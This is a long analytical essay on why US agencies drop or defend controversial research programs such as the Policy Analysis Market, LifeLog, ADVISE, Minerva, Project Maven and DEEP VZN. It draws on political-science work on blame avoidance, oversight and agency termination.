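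Some academics worried that Pentagon money from the Minerva program was shaping what social scientists studied, as Redden reported in *Pentagon Proposes Cuts to Social Science Research* (2020). Other critics thought Minerva had never quite achieved its aims, according to WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020). That year the Trump administration tried to end the program by directing the Pentagon's Basic Research Office, in the budget request for fiscal 2021, to stop funding it, according to COSSA's *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program*. Evans, a philosopher who later lost three Defense Department projects, blames an under secretary who did not believe in the social sciences. But a budget request has no force unless Congress agrees to it, and Minerva survived.

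In 2025 the Department of Defense ended the grants itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out his priorities in late January, and news of the cuts appeared on March 2. On March 7 the department announced in *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research* (2025) that it was stopping 91 studies and would save more than $30 million in the first year. The 91 included all of Minerva and some work outside it, such as an Army-funded project on AI policy that Evans's team was running. The department told Evans that the work no longer fitted its priorities, which was its standard explanation. He thinks that closing Minerva may have violated Congress's authorization.

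The official reasons were fiscal responsibility and the need to concentrate on advanced military technology. The $30 million in savings is a weak explanation, because it was about 0.02 percent of the department's research, development and testing budget that year. Hegseth's dislike of the subject matter probably mattered more. He had said that the department "does not do climate crap", and the release singled out research on climate change, migration and social trends.

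*Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025), a fuller text of the release published by the magazine Defence Leaders, lists ten of the cancelled studies, including "Future Fish Wars" and "Weaponized Conspiracies". The Pentagon published these examples itself, whereas in 2003 two senators searched the futures market's website for examples that would embarrass the Pentagon.

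Another title on the list was about the causes of instability in Africa, a subject similar to Camelot's. Minerva was much harder to bring down with a single scandal because it was open about who was paying and funded many separate university projects, which one dishonest consultant could not have discredited all at once. These safeguards didn't help once the defense secretary wanted the department out of social science altogether.

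### Forecasting after the futures market

Eight years after the Pentagon dropped the Policy Analysis Market, the intelligence agencies were funding a quite similar program called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), used it to look for better ways to combine many people's forecasts and checked the results against real events, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*.

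Five teams took part. One, at George Mason University, where Hanson worked, won a $2.2 million contract for a project called DAGGRE (George Mason University, 2011). This was more than twice what DARPA had planned to pay Net Exchange for the Policy Analysis Market. In *Announcing*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that DAGGRE had finally put into practice the combinatorial method he was unable to demonstrate in 2003.

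The method had improved since then. The earlier laboratory tests had covered all the combinations of just eight yes-or-no questions. A hundred such questions have about 10^30 possible combinations, and no computer could store a price for each. DAGGRE used a Bayes net, a diagram of which questions directly affect which others, and calculated the remaining probabilities from it. If the diagram is a tree, so that each question depends directly on at most one other, a hundred questions need only 199 numbers: one for the first question and two for each of the other 99. Hanson's team could calculate exact probabilities quickly as long as the diagram was close to a tree.

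In May 2013 the team switched from forecasting world events to forecasting science and technology, which it said would make better use of the combinatorial method. *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), by the AI safety research nonprofit MIRI, quotes the team's announcement. The new project was called SciCast, and IARPA paid for it through another program, ForeST. Anyone in the world aged 18 or over could join. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the engineers' association IEEE became formal partners.

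The table below compares DAGGRE and SciCast with the 2003 plan. Their figures come from a presentation by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013), *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. SciCast had not yet opened, so its figures are forecasts.

| | Policy Analysis Market | DAGGRE | SciCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Planned for 2003 | September 2011 to May 2013 | From about November 2013 |
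| Sponsor | DARPA's Information Awareness Office | IARPA | IARPA |
| Subject | Instability, military activity and casualties in the Middle East | Foreign events | Science and technology |
| Questions at a time | About 100 | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Users | 100 testers, then the public | About 300 a month | About 3,000 a month |
| Reward for accuracy | Real money | None | None |

DAGGRE paid its users about $3,000 a month, presumably in total, regardless of how well they forecast. Nobody could make money by correctly predicting a death, which removed the basis for Daschle's claim that a market would encourage terrorism. Dorgan's moral objection was also weaker, since intelligence analysts routinely forecast whether a foreign leader will survive the year.

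The new names were also harder to mock. IARPA called its program "estimation" and described SciCast as a "tournament", although the researchers still called their system a prediction market. The publicity was friendlier too. George Mason introduced DAGGRE by asking what would have happened if someone had accurately predicted the September 11 attacks. IARPA's ACE page lists articles including one on how "superforecasters" think and another on their predictions for the NBA finals.

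DAGGRE, an IARPA program, forecast foreign events for 20 months, so the subject and the mathematics cannot fully explain why the 2003 market failed politically. The most important difference was probably that DAGGRE's participants did not bet money. But the program also had no connection to Poindexter, and it did not start during a fight over domestic surveillance.

### LifeLog and ADVISE

LifeLog was DARPA's plan to record one person's life in a form that a computer could search and computerized assistants could draw on. According to the solicitation reproduced in *DARPA's LifeLog program overview*, the agency wanted software that could trace the "threads" of a life through events and relationships. The researchers were to test the system on themselves, using cameras, GPS, medical sensors, and an index of the emails they sent and the payments they made, according to Trench Art.

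The controversy over LifeLog began in May 2003 with the article *DARPA Wants Your Life Indexable and Searchable*. Civil libertarians said that the government could use a searchable record of a person's life to profile its potential enemies. Safire, whose column had made Total Information Awareness notorious, attacked LifeLog too. The project belonged to a different DARPA office from Poindexter's, and it was still running after Congress closed his office in September.

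DARPA dropped LifeLog about four months later, in late January 2004, according to *LifeLog Dead* (2004). *Trench Art* puts the decision in February and attributes it to Tether, DARPA's director. The agency's spokeswoman said only that there had been "a change in priorities", and researchers close to the project did not know why it had ended. Privacy concerns are the obvious explanation, since DARPA had just lost an entire office over them, but no official confirmed this. The cancellation came eight months after the first article, which suggests that DARPA was not reacting to a single bad headline.

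DARPA soon revived much of the idea behind LifeLog. That September, *Pentagon's LifeLog Revived* (2004) described ASSIST, a project that would use sensors in soldiers' gear to record what they saw, said and did in combat, so that commanders could reconstruct the fighting. ASSIST kept much of LifeLog's technology but was more modest, and recording soldiers on patrol is easier to justify than recording a civilian's whole life.

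In 2003, the Department of Homeland Security started its own data-mining program, ADVISE (Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight, and Semantic Enhancement). It was meant to search large collections of data for links that might lead to terrorists, and display them as charts. Poindexter's office had been trying to do something similar. Analysts already had a prototype that used some data on US citizens, according to a spending bill that The Washington Times (2007) quoted.

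Congress treated ADVISE much more gently than Total Information Awareness. In September 2006 it ordered an investigation by the department's inspector general but allowed $40 million in funding. (EFF's *Analysis Dissemination Visualization Insight and Semantic Enhancement (ADVISE)* puts the cost of the whole system at $42 million, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) Congress also asked its own auditors to examine the program.

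In February 2007, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had added security controls but had not assessed the risks to privacy (GAO 2007). According to News On 6's *DHS Kills Off Data-Mining Program*, the inspector general and the privacy office then found that the department had used personal information in three pilot tests before completing the required privacy assessments. Homeland Security had therefore broken a rule, which DARPA had not done in 2003.

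The department had suspended ADVISE by late August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*, and soon scrapped it. The department's stated reason, quoted by EFF, was that commercial products could now do much the same job and cost far less to maintain. GAO, however, recorded that the department had terminated the tool after several reports that raised privacy concerns.

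A third explanation is lack of support. The inspector general had warned in the summer that ADVISE was close to cancellation because too few people inside the department backed it, as Lipowicz (2007) reported in *Data mining program near rock bottom*. These three explanations may all be true. If analysts had badly wanted the software, the department could have completed the missing assessments and carried on. But ADVISE had few enthusiastic users, two reports had criticized it, and a cheaper product was on the market, so the department had little reason to keep it. Buying commercial software also let the department continue this kind of analysis.

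### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. It resembles LifeLog and ADVISE only loosely, because it began with drone video instead of records of ordinary people's lives, but it also used software to search surveillance data. Maven has grown enormously despite strong public opposition.

Google was an early contractor and tried to conceal its role by working through another company, ECS Federal. Its executives played the contract down as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) revealed that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. In early June 2018, news broke that Google would not renew the contract.

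Google's employees could influence their company but not the Pentagon, which still wanted the software. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data company Palantir took over the work shortly afterwards, and the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion by May 2025. The system shows commanders information on a digital map, and every regional US military command uses it.

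Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", a status that would give it stable funding. Cancelling Maven now would take away a tool that commanders use every day, whereas Camelot and LifeLog ended before anyone could depend on them.

Google has since returned to military work. In 2026 it signed a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, although more than 600 employees had urged it to refuse, according to *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware). Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the employees' leverage now appears limited.

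Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon program on drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that it withdrew after an ethics review. Private companies, like government agencies, sometimes give a blander public reason for ending controversial work than the one in their internal records.

### Virus hunting and biodefense

DEEP VZN was a $125 million plan by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Washington State University led the work. Over five years, the program would prepare workers in 12 countries to collect and analyze viruses safely, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. The researchers were interested in three virus families, including coronaviruses and the relatives of Ebola and Nipah.

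The program aimed to find viruses, not enhance them, so the dispute differed from the one over gain-of-function research. Critics feared that someone would catch an unknown virus while collecting or studying it and start the pandemic the program was meant to prevent. They also doubted that a development agency could supervise such work.

Some of the early warnings came from officials in President Biden's White House, according to DT Next. Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, used his position to block the money. "I held all funding for the program," he said in a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*. This was a slight exaggeration, since the program had received about 10 percent of its promised funding, but it never got permission to begin field work.

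USAID began winding DEEP VZN down in July 2023 without announcing it. Senate appropriators mentioned the decision in one sentence of a document dated July 20. The public found out in September, when the medical journal The BMJ published an investigation (summarized in a press release by BMJ Group, 2023). USAID said the decision was about which investments to make. But *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns* (Donovan Smith, 2023) reported that it came after Risch and others warned of an accidental outbreak. A pandemic had made those warnings much easier to believe, and DEEP VZN had not yet produced results to weigh against them.

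The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, handles dangerous pathogens in laboratories that include the highest level of containment. Its research would guide the response to a biological attack. According to RAND's *A Countering Bioterrorism Facility Worth a Second Look* (2017), President Trump's 2017 budget proposal would have eliminated the center's funding, stopped all its research by March 2018 and then closed it. RAND argued that closing the center without replacing its work could put the country at risk.

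Because this was a budget proposal, NBACC's supporters had months to oppose it. In September the House voted to restore the center's entire $60 million budget, according to Tradeline's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding* (2017). With the support of Maryland's lawmakers, the Senate passed a defense bill that barred the government from spending money to close, move or shrink the center for at least a year, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland lawmakers move to block Fort Detrick biolab shutdown* (2017). Neither bill was law yet.

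NBACC had practical advantages over DEEP VZN. It had a large building, other agencies that relied on its work, and members of Congress who represented the area. DEEP VZN's field work was to take place abroad and had not started. The comparison is imperfect because the threat to NBACC came from a spending cut, not a public scandal. Its survival shows that Congress will defend a laboratory that works with deadly pathogens, but not how the same lawmakers would have reacted to an accident there.

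In March 2022, Russia was using a Pentagon biosecurity program in propaganda alleging that Ukraine planned to use biological weapons. The Biden administration had proposed cutting the program's budget, but Congress moved to reject the cut and provide $229 million, according to Roll Call's *Congress rejects Biden's proposed cut to biosafety program* (2022).

An accusation from abroad helped to end Project Camelot in 1965, but that accusation came from a friendly country, was partly true, and suited the State Department. This time, Russia had invaded Ukraine two weeks earlier, and cutting the program then might have looked like an admission that Russia's accusation was true.

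## Why do officials drop a program instead of defending it?

Officials drop a controversial program when defending it would hurt them more than dropping it. This is nearly always true of a small research program, because any benefit is uncertain and years away, while the criticism is immediate. Most of their reasons have little to do with the quality of the research. In some cases, though, the better explanation is simply that elected politicians learned of a program they thought the government shouldn't be running and stopped it.

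### Blame and credit

Voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians often pass up a chance at credit to avoid blame. Political scientists have studied this habit, which they call blame avoidance, since the 1980s. To avoid blame, a politician may keep an awkward subject off the agenda, leave the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or join the critics once they are clearly winning. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, helped stop the Policy Analysis Market a day after two Democrats denounced it. That looks like blame avoidance, although he may simply have agreed with the critics.

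A small model shows how lopsided the choice can be. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose an official defends a program only if

expected credit + cost of dropping the program > cost of the controversy.

Suppose a program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and a success would earn the official in charge 5 units of credit, for an expected gain of 0.5. If he defends the program, the controversy will last five days and he will lose 1 unit a day. Dropping it ends the controversy at once, so he drops it rather than lose 5 units for an expected gain of 0.5. If the program had an ally, such as a committee chairman, who would make him lose 6 units for dropping it, he would defend it, because the expected credit and the avoided loss would total 6.5 units, more than the 5 he would lose to the controversy.

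| Program | Expected credit | Cost of dropping it | Cost of the controversy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally, 10% chance of success | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | Drop |
| No ally, 20% chance of success | 1 | 0 | 5 | Drop |
| No ally, certain to succeed | 5 | 0 | 5 | Tie |
| Ally, 10% chance of success | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Defend |
| Ally, no chance of success | 0 | 6 | 5 | Defend |

With these numbers, the quality of the research hardly matters. An official would keep a worthless program if it had a strong ally, but would only break even by defending one that was certain to work and had no ally. The model may also explain why officials act so fast. Without an ally, defending the program is worthwhile only if the controversy will end within half a day. If an official expects it to last longer, each day he waits to cancel the program leaves him worse off.

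So far the model weights gains and losses equally, and the official still drops the program. The tendency to notice losses more than gains matters for better programs. If the expected credit were 6, the official would defend the program against a controversy that counted as a loss of 5, but if he felt every loss twice as strongly, the controversy would count as 10 and he would drop the program. But the ally's penalty is also a loss, so it would double from 6 to 12.

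The Policy Analysis Market was close to the first row of the table. Paul Wolfowitz, who announced its end, had only just learned of the program from a newspaper. The Fort Detrick biodefense laboratory had Maryland's members of Congress to fight for it, though it faced a budget cut rather than a scandal. The Pentagon defended Total Information Awareness for ten months, perhaps because the credit for preventing another September 11 would have been enormous.

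The assumption that dropping a program ends the controversy was badly wrong in 2003. After the market was dropped, Senator Ron Wyden immediately demanded the end of the office behind it. The model also leaves out the effect on later critics, who learn that a single press conference can stop a program.

Some evidence suggests that politicians fear blame more than they need to. *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) discusses findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits. If voters forgive benefit cuts, they are unlikely to remember a $600,000 research project. But a deputy secretary of defense doesn't stand for election. He has to worry about the president and the senators who control his budget, and they were already angry.

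Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in experiments that people think better of a leader who accepts responsibility for a crisis than of one who deflects the blame. But an official can accept responsibility while cancelling the program, so this isn't evidence that defending it would have been popular.

### Why the first scrutiny is often hostile

Critics have an easier time attacking a program if nobody in Congress has looked at it before. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff look for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies, such as access to information and the right to sue, and waits for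 them to complain.

Magazinnik (2020) presents the argument to MIT students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*. It assumes that members of Congress want to be reelected, so they seek credit and avoid blame. Routine patrols take up their time and mostly turn up things that no constituent cares about. Members prefer alarms, which require almost no effort from them because other people do the monitoring, and each alarm comes with someone who will be grateful for help. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) adds that fire-alarm oversight gets headlines, while the political scientist Morris Fiorina pointed out in the 1980s that routine oversight is politically unrewarding.

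If this is right, Congress can go years without asking serious questions about a small program and then ask only hostile ones. The market roughly fits this pattern. DARPA described the research behind it in a May 2003 report to Congress, but there was no outcry until the senators' press conference two months later.

Earlier questions, even unfriendly ones, might have helped the program. A skeptical staff member could have had the reference to Yasser Arafat removed from the sample screen. Members who had asked about the project and accepted the answers would also have had a reason to defend it, or at least to keep quiet. People who complain about a program have no particular reason to look for facts in its favor, and Wyden and Byron Dorgan had relied on the website alone.

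The theory doesn't fit perfectly, because no citizen or interest group raised this alarm. The two senators found the website themselves while looking for waste, which was closer to a patrol. Congress may also patrol more than the theory implies. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) used new data to argue that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Still, a project worth less than a million dollars and funded from a lump sum of many millions is among the least likely to get regular attention.

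### Weighing money against lives

Many people were angry about the market because it mixed money with death, a reaction psychologists have studied. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) starts from the observation that people treat some values, such as life and justice, as sacred, and refuse to compare them with ordinary goods such as money. It calls a choice that requires this comparison a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, a tragic trade-off.

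In one of their experiments, 228 participants read about Robert, an official who managed health care at a large hospital. Some read that he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment, salaries and other hospital needs. Others read that he had only one liver for Johnny and another equally sick boy. The researchers also varied whether Robert saved Johnny, and whether he decided easily and quickly or found the decision very difficult and thought about it at length. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions.

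Participants then rated Robert's decision on seven-point scales, for example from moral to immoral, and the researchers combined several of these into a measure of outrage. These were the averages:

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a child's life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better when he had to choose between two children, but worse when he had to choose between a child and money. Participants were least outraged (1.51) if he quickly paid for the transplant, and most outraged (5.71) if he thought for a long time and kept the money. In that last case they were also most inclined to want him punished, for instance by dismissal.

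Participants were more outraged at Robert if he hesitated, even when he then did what most people thought was right. Those who read that he had paid for Johnny's transplant gave an average outrage score of 2.45. The average was 1.51 if he decided quickly, so it must have been about 3.4 if he decided slowly, assuming the two groups were of similar size.

In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about routine purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, although libertarians were hardly bothered by either.

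The researchers also asked these students about an elected member of the student government who had refused to oppose funding for a campus group. The group had invited a speaker who favored selling adoption rights, but he had not endorsed the idea or invited the speaker himself. Students who were more outraged by taboo purchases still tended to judge him more harshly, though the correlations were modest, at 0.29 and 0.36 for two components of outrage. Wolfowitz was in a similar position on the morning of July 29. He had nothing to do with the market, but if he had asked for time to look into it, he would have been seen as willing to consider betting on assassinations.

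A careful defense can therefore make matters worse. To defend the market, an official would have had to explain why forecasts of American casualties were useful, why the bets were too small to tempt a murderer, and why better forecasts were worth the offense. Each point is reasonable, but making all three would have shown that the department had thought calmly about putting a price on people's deaths. A two-week review would have looked like hesitation, even if it had ended in cancellation. DARPA's statement on the Monday evening had this problem on a small scale, since it praised markets as a forecasting tool and promised to reconsider the program.

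The experiments were quite different from a Senate hearing. Participants judged a fictional official from a short description, and the researchers changed the speed and difficulty of the decision together, so their effects can't be separated. Forecasting a death is also different from refusing to prevent one. But deliberation had a large effect, which reversed when no money was involved, so a general dislike of slow officials can't explain it.

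Defenders can sometimes escape the problem by describing the choice differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A defender of the market could have said that the government had to choose between offending people and missing a warning that might save lives. The gain-of-function debate already had this form in 2014, because both sides were talking about lives lost in a pandemic. That may be one reason the White House could promise a long deliberation without the deliberation itself causing a scandal.

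### Repugnance

The economist Alvin Roth studies transactions that some people want to make and others want to prevent because they find them repugnant. *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007) includes the 2003 market among its examples and quotes Senator Barbara Boxer, who said there was "something very sick about it" and wanted those responsible fired.

Repugnance is hard to predict, according to Roth, because people judge similar transactions very differently. In 1990 Congress let American companies trade rights to pollute, with little public controversy. A year later, a World Bank memo caused an outcry by suggesting that it would be efficient to locate polluting industries in poor countries. General prediction markets were doing well while senators were denouncing DARPA's. The agency therefore deserves some sympathy for misjudging the reaction, though a contract on Arafat's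 assassination was clearly likely to provoke objections.

Roth also thinks economists too often respond to repugnance as if a clear enough argument about the benefits will overcome it. He and his colleagues once offered Boston two ways of assigning children to public schools. One would have let some pairs of families each get the school they preferred by, in effect, trading the priority their children had at an older sibling's school. Boston rejected it because people thought such a trade was inappropriate.

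Changing a transaction that people object to has worked better than arguing for it. Selling a kidney is illegal in the United States, but doctors have accepted exchanges in which two patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, so each patient gets a kidney and nobody is paid. Life insurance once seemed repugnant because it was a bet on someone's death, and laws dealt with part of that objection by limiting who could benefit from a policy. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained that a policy on a stranger gives its owner "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Tom Daschle made nearly the same argument against the Policy Analysis Market.

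The intelligence agencies' later forecasting project, DAGGRE, also changed the transaction by not paying people for accurate forecasts. The market's team could not have made such a change in the one day it had, because redesigning a project takes months.

### Protecting the rest of the agency

The person who decides whether to defend a small program usually runs many others. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has studied how agencies gain and use a good reputation, notably in *Reputation and Power*, his book on the Food and Drug Administration. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an agency's reputation as "a set of beliefs about an organization's capacities, intentions, history, and mission". Several audiences hold these beliefs, and each may want something different. The paper connects reputation with autonomy, the freedom to act without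 detailed instructions.

DARPA depends more than most agencies on its managers' freedom to choose their own projects. If senators decide that the managers have poor judgment, the senators may start choosing projects for them. One embarrassing project can threaten many others, so the agency's leaders may drop it even if they think it is sound.

This consideration can outweigh even a strong ally's threat. In the model above, suppose that each day of argument also brings a 1 percent chance of losing a larger program worth 100 units to the official. That adds about 1 unit a day to the expected loss, so the total for five days of controversy rises from 5 units to about 10. The ally's threat and the expected credit total only 6.5 units, so the official drops the program.

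In July 2003, giving up the Policy Analysis Market must have seemed a small loss if it helped protect a larger program, Total Information Awareness. The market had cost well under 1 percent of what John Poindexter's office had requested for that fiscal year, and negotiators had yet to decide whether to accept the Senate's cut to the whole office. Dropping the market did not save the office.

Project Camelot may be a more successful example of dropping a program to protect related research. Robert McNamara cancelled the study just before a congressional inquiry was due, and the Pentagon's wider research on foreign areas soon recovered. The Army gave the same researchers similar work the next day, which suggests that officials were giving up the name more than the research.

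Reputation can explain almost any decision after the fact, because an agency might also defend a program to look competent or loyal to its staff. *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework* (Maor, 2016) predicts how an agency's relationship with its audience may affect its behavior, but the article is conceptual and does not test these predictions. For the Policy Analysis Market, the best evidence is that the Pentagon gave way while the larger budget was still under negotiation, though no official is on record as saying that this was the reason.

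### Was this just democratic control?

A quick cancellation may be what a democracy should do when officials spend public money on something the public would reject, though all these explanations make it sound like a failure of nerve. Voters do not choose DARPA's program managers and cannot directly remove them. On this view, cancelling the market was a success, because two elected senators discovered the project, objected in public, and got it stopped before anyone had placed a bet.

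McCubbins and Schwartz themselves favored fire alarms. In Magazinnik's summary, they conclude that alarms make oversight take so little effort that Congress will not neglect it, and that agencies are therefore highly accountable. Other research also suggests that public criticism from Congress is useful. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, and Selin treats oversight as partly a signal. A cancellation can show every other agency what Congress will not tolerate, which may matter more than the project itself.

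Cancelling a program quickly is also easier to justify than the market's designers allow. If it is wrong for the American government to sponsor bets on the overthrow of a friendly king, it is wrong however accurate the prices are, and a long review of their accuracy would be irrelevant. Another reason not to wait is that programs become harder to stop as they grow, as Jim Harper argued about surveillance.

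However, control by alarm may discourage the people an agency most needs. Magazinnik describes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which civil servants earn less than they could in the private sector. Only those who care strongly about policy become experts, and they do so because they expect some freedom to use what they learn. Job security encourages them further. If politicians can end years of work in a morning, fewer such people will become experts. But the same model also gives a reason to watch them closely, since the people with the most expertise, like Poindexter, also have the strongest preferences of their own.

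Cancellation looks most like democratic control where officials had hidden something or broken a rule. A consultant for Project Camelot misled Chilean scholars about who was funding it. The Department of Homeland Security broke privacy rules when it tested ADVISE, and scrapped the program only after auditors and inspectors had investigated. The long fight over Total Information Awareness also looks more like control than panic, since Congress demanded a report and debated two restrictions before it wrote the law.

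The Policy Analysis Market had a public website, so it is harder to say that DARPA had hidden it, although Wyden said his request for more details went unanswered. But senators and officials who wanted to exercise control would presumably have checked the main accusations, and nobody asked the team about them. The Pentagon would have had no reason to ask if it mainly wanted the story to end.

Blame avoidance also explains better than principle why officials kept some cancellations quiet or barely explained them. The US Agency for International Development began closing its virus-hunting program DEEP VZN without an announcement, and DARPA attributed the end of LifeLog to "a change in priorities". An official who stops a program on principle has good reason to say so, because other agencies can learn from the decision only if they hear about it.

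Poindexter's research continued in secret after its public cancellation, which suggests that the cancellation gave the public little control. Agencies had not simply ignored Congress, which authorized and funded the secret work, but the public could no longer follow what happened to it.

None of the explanations accounts well for the end of Minerva, the Pentagon's social science program, in 2025. Officials had no sudden scandal to escape. The defense secretary disliked the research and his department advertised the cancellations, so he apparently wanted credit for stopping the program, a motive the simple model leaves out. The decision could be called democratic control, since voters had elected the president who appointed him, but Congress had authorized Minerva and may not have agreed.

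Both accounts can be true of the market because they concern different people. Wyden and Dorgan could sincerely have been exercising control over a project they thought was wrong, while the officials who gave in within a day were avoiding blame. An ally or an earlier briefing might have made the officials braver, but only a different design, such as DAGGRE's, could have answered Dorgan's objection to a government that sponsors bets on assassination.

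## What predicts whether a controversial program survives?

A program is most likely to survive a controversy if people outside the office that runs it depend on it and can fight for it. It is also safer if Congress created it by law, and if it has lasted a decade or so. Some of the evidence comes from political scientists who have followed hundreds of federal agencies and spending programs over decades, but hardly any of these were small research projects in a scandal. The rest comes from the programs in the earlier sections, which are much closer to that description, but there are only about a dozen of them.

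### What a yearly risk adds up to

The usual measure in this research is the termination hazard, the probability that a program running at the start of a year ends during that year. If the hazard stays at h every year, the share of programs still running after n years is (1 − h)^n. After ten years, 82 percent of programs are still running if the hazard is 2 percent, but only 35 percent if it is 10 percent.

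| Termination hazard per year | Alive after 10 years | Alive after 20 years | Alive after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 4% | 66% | 44% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

A controversy suddenly raises a program's risk of cancellation. A program that faces a 2 percent risk in each of nine ordinary years and a 50 percent risk in one bad year has a 42 percent chance of lasting the decade (0.98^9 × 0.5). Its chance would be about the same if it faced an 8.4 percent risk every year, so the number of programs that lasted ten years can't be used on its own to tell a steady risk from a sudden jump.

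### Why the large studies disagree

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman published a comparison of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 15 percent of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) recount in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. That is a hazard of about 0.3 percent a year. (Some later authors give the result as 27 of 421 agencies, or 6 percent, but the 421 apparently includes agencies founded after 1923.)

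In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) listed 426 agencies that the government had created since 1946. It had ended 251 of them by the end of 1997. That is 59 percent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62. His data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the average termination rate was about 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

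Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, many of which dated from the founding of the government, and he admitted that this favored continuity. He also missed any agency that began and ended between his two dates. Suppose a government creates ten agencies a year, five that last two years and five that last 50. At any moment it has 10 short-lived agencies and 250 long-lived ones, so a snapshot would suggest that 96 percent of agencies are durable, when only half of those created are.

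Whether an agency survived also depends on how an ending is defined. Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one, but he did if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff carried on. In 1995, for example, Republicans in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The National Biological Service also ended as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the third target, the Geological Survey, which survived.

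### What made agencies more or less likely to end

Lewis used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies an agency's risk of termination without assuming how that risk changes as the agency ages. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Together, these effects more than tripled the risk for an agency created under one party's full control and later facing the other party's full control.

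Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. If the yearly risk of termination falls from 4 to 2 percent, the share of agencies that survive ten years rises from 66 to 82 percent. Congress may pass laws mainly for agencies that already have strong support, so this difference does not prove that passing a law protects an agency. A separate line in the budget, which Lewis used as a rough measure of size, made no clear difference to survival.

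Boin and colleagues looked for the same effects among 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 16 of which still existed in 2007. Those created by law had lasted an average of 36.9 years, compared with 22.8 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order had lasted an average of 8.5 years. But the effect of an organization's original design changed as the organization aged, and eight organizations are too few for much confidence.

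The New Deal organizations also show that an agency can be abolished without a hostile party in power. Of those that ended, 83 percent were abolished while Democrats, who had created them, controlled both the White House and Congress. This is weaker evidence against Lewis than it looks, because some were relief bodies meant for an emergency and Democrats governed for much of the period.

Party also affects spending programs. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) found that federal domestic programs fared worse when the partisan makeup of Congress had shifted since their creation. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those getting a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were at no greater risk of closure.

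### Is a new program more vulnerable than an old one?

Agencies seem to be most at risk a few years after their creation. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied 395 postwar agencies, of which 227 had ended. They found that the risk of an agency ending started low, peaked at around five years and then declined. The exact peak is uncertain, because one of their methods could not distinguish year two from year five and others put the peak between five and twelve years.

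One explanation is that politicians learn about agencies from rare events, and that news about an agency is usually bad. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, politicians wait for evidence first. An agency with a long clean record has more evidence in its favor to weigh against one piece of bad news.

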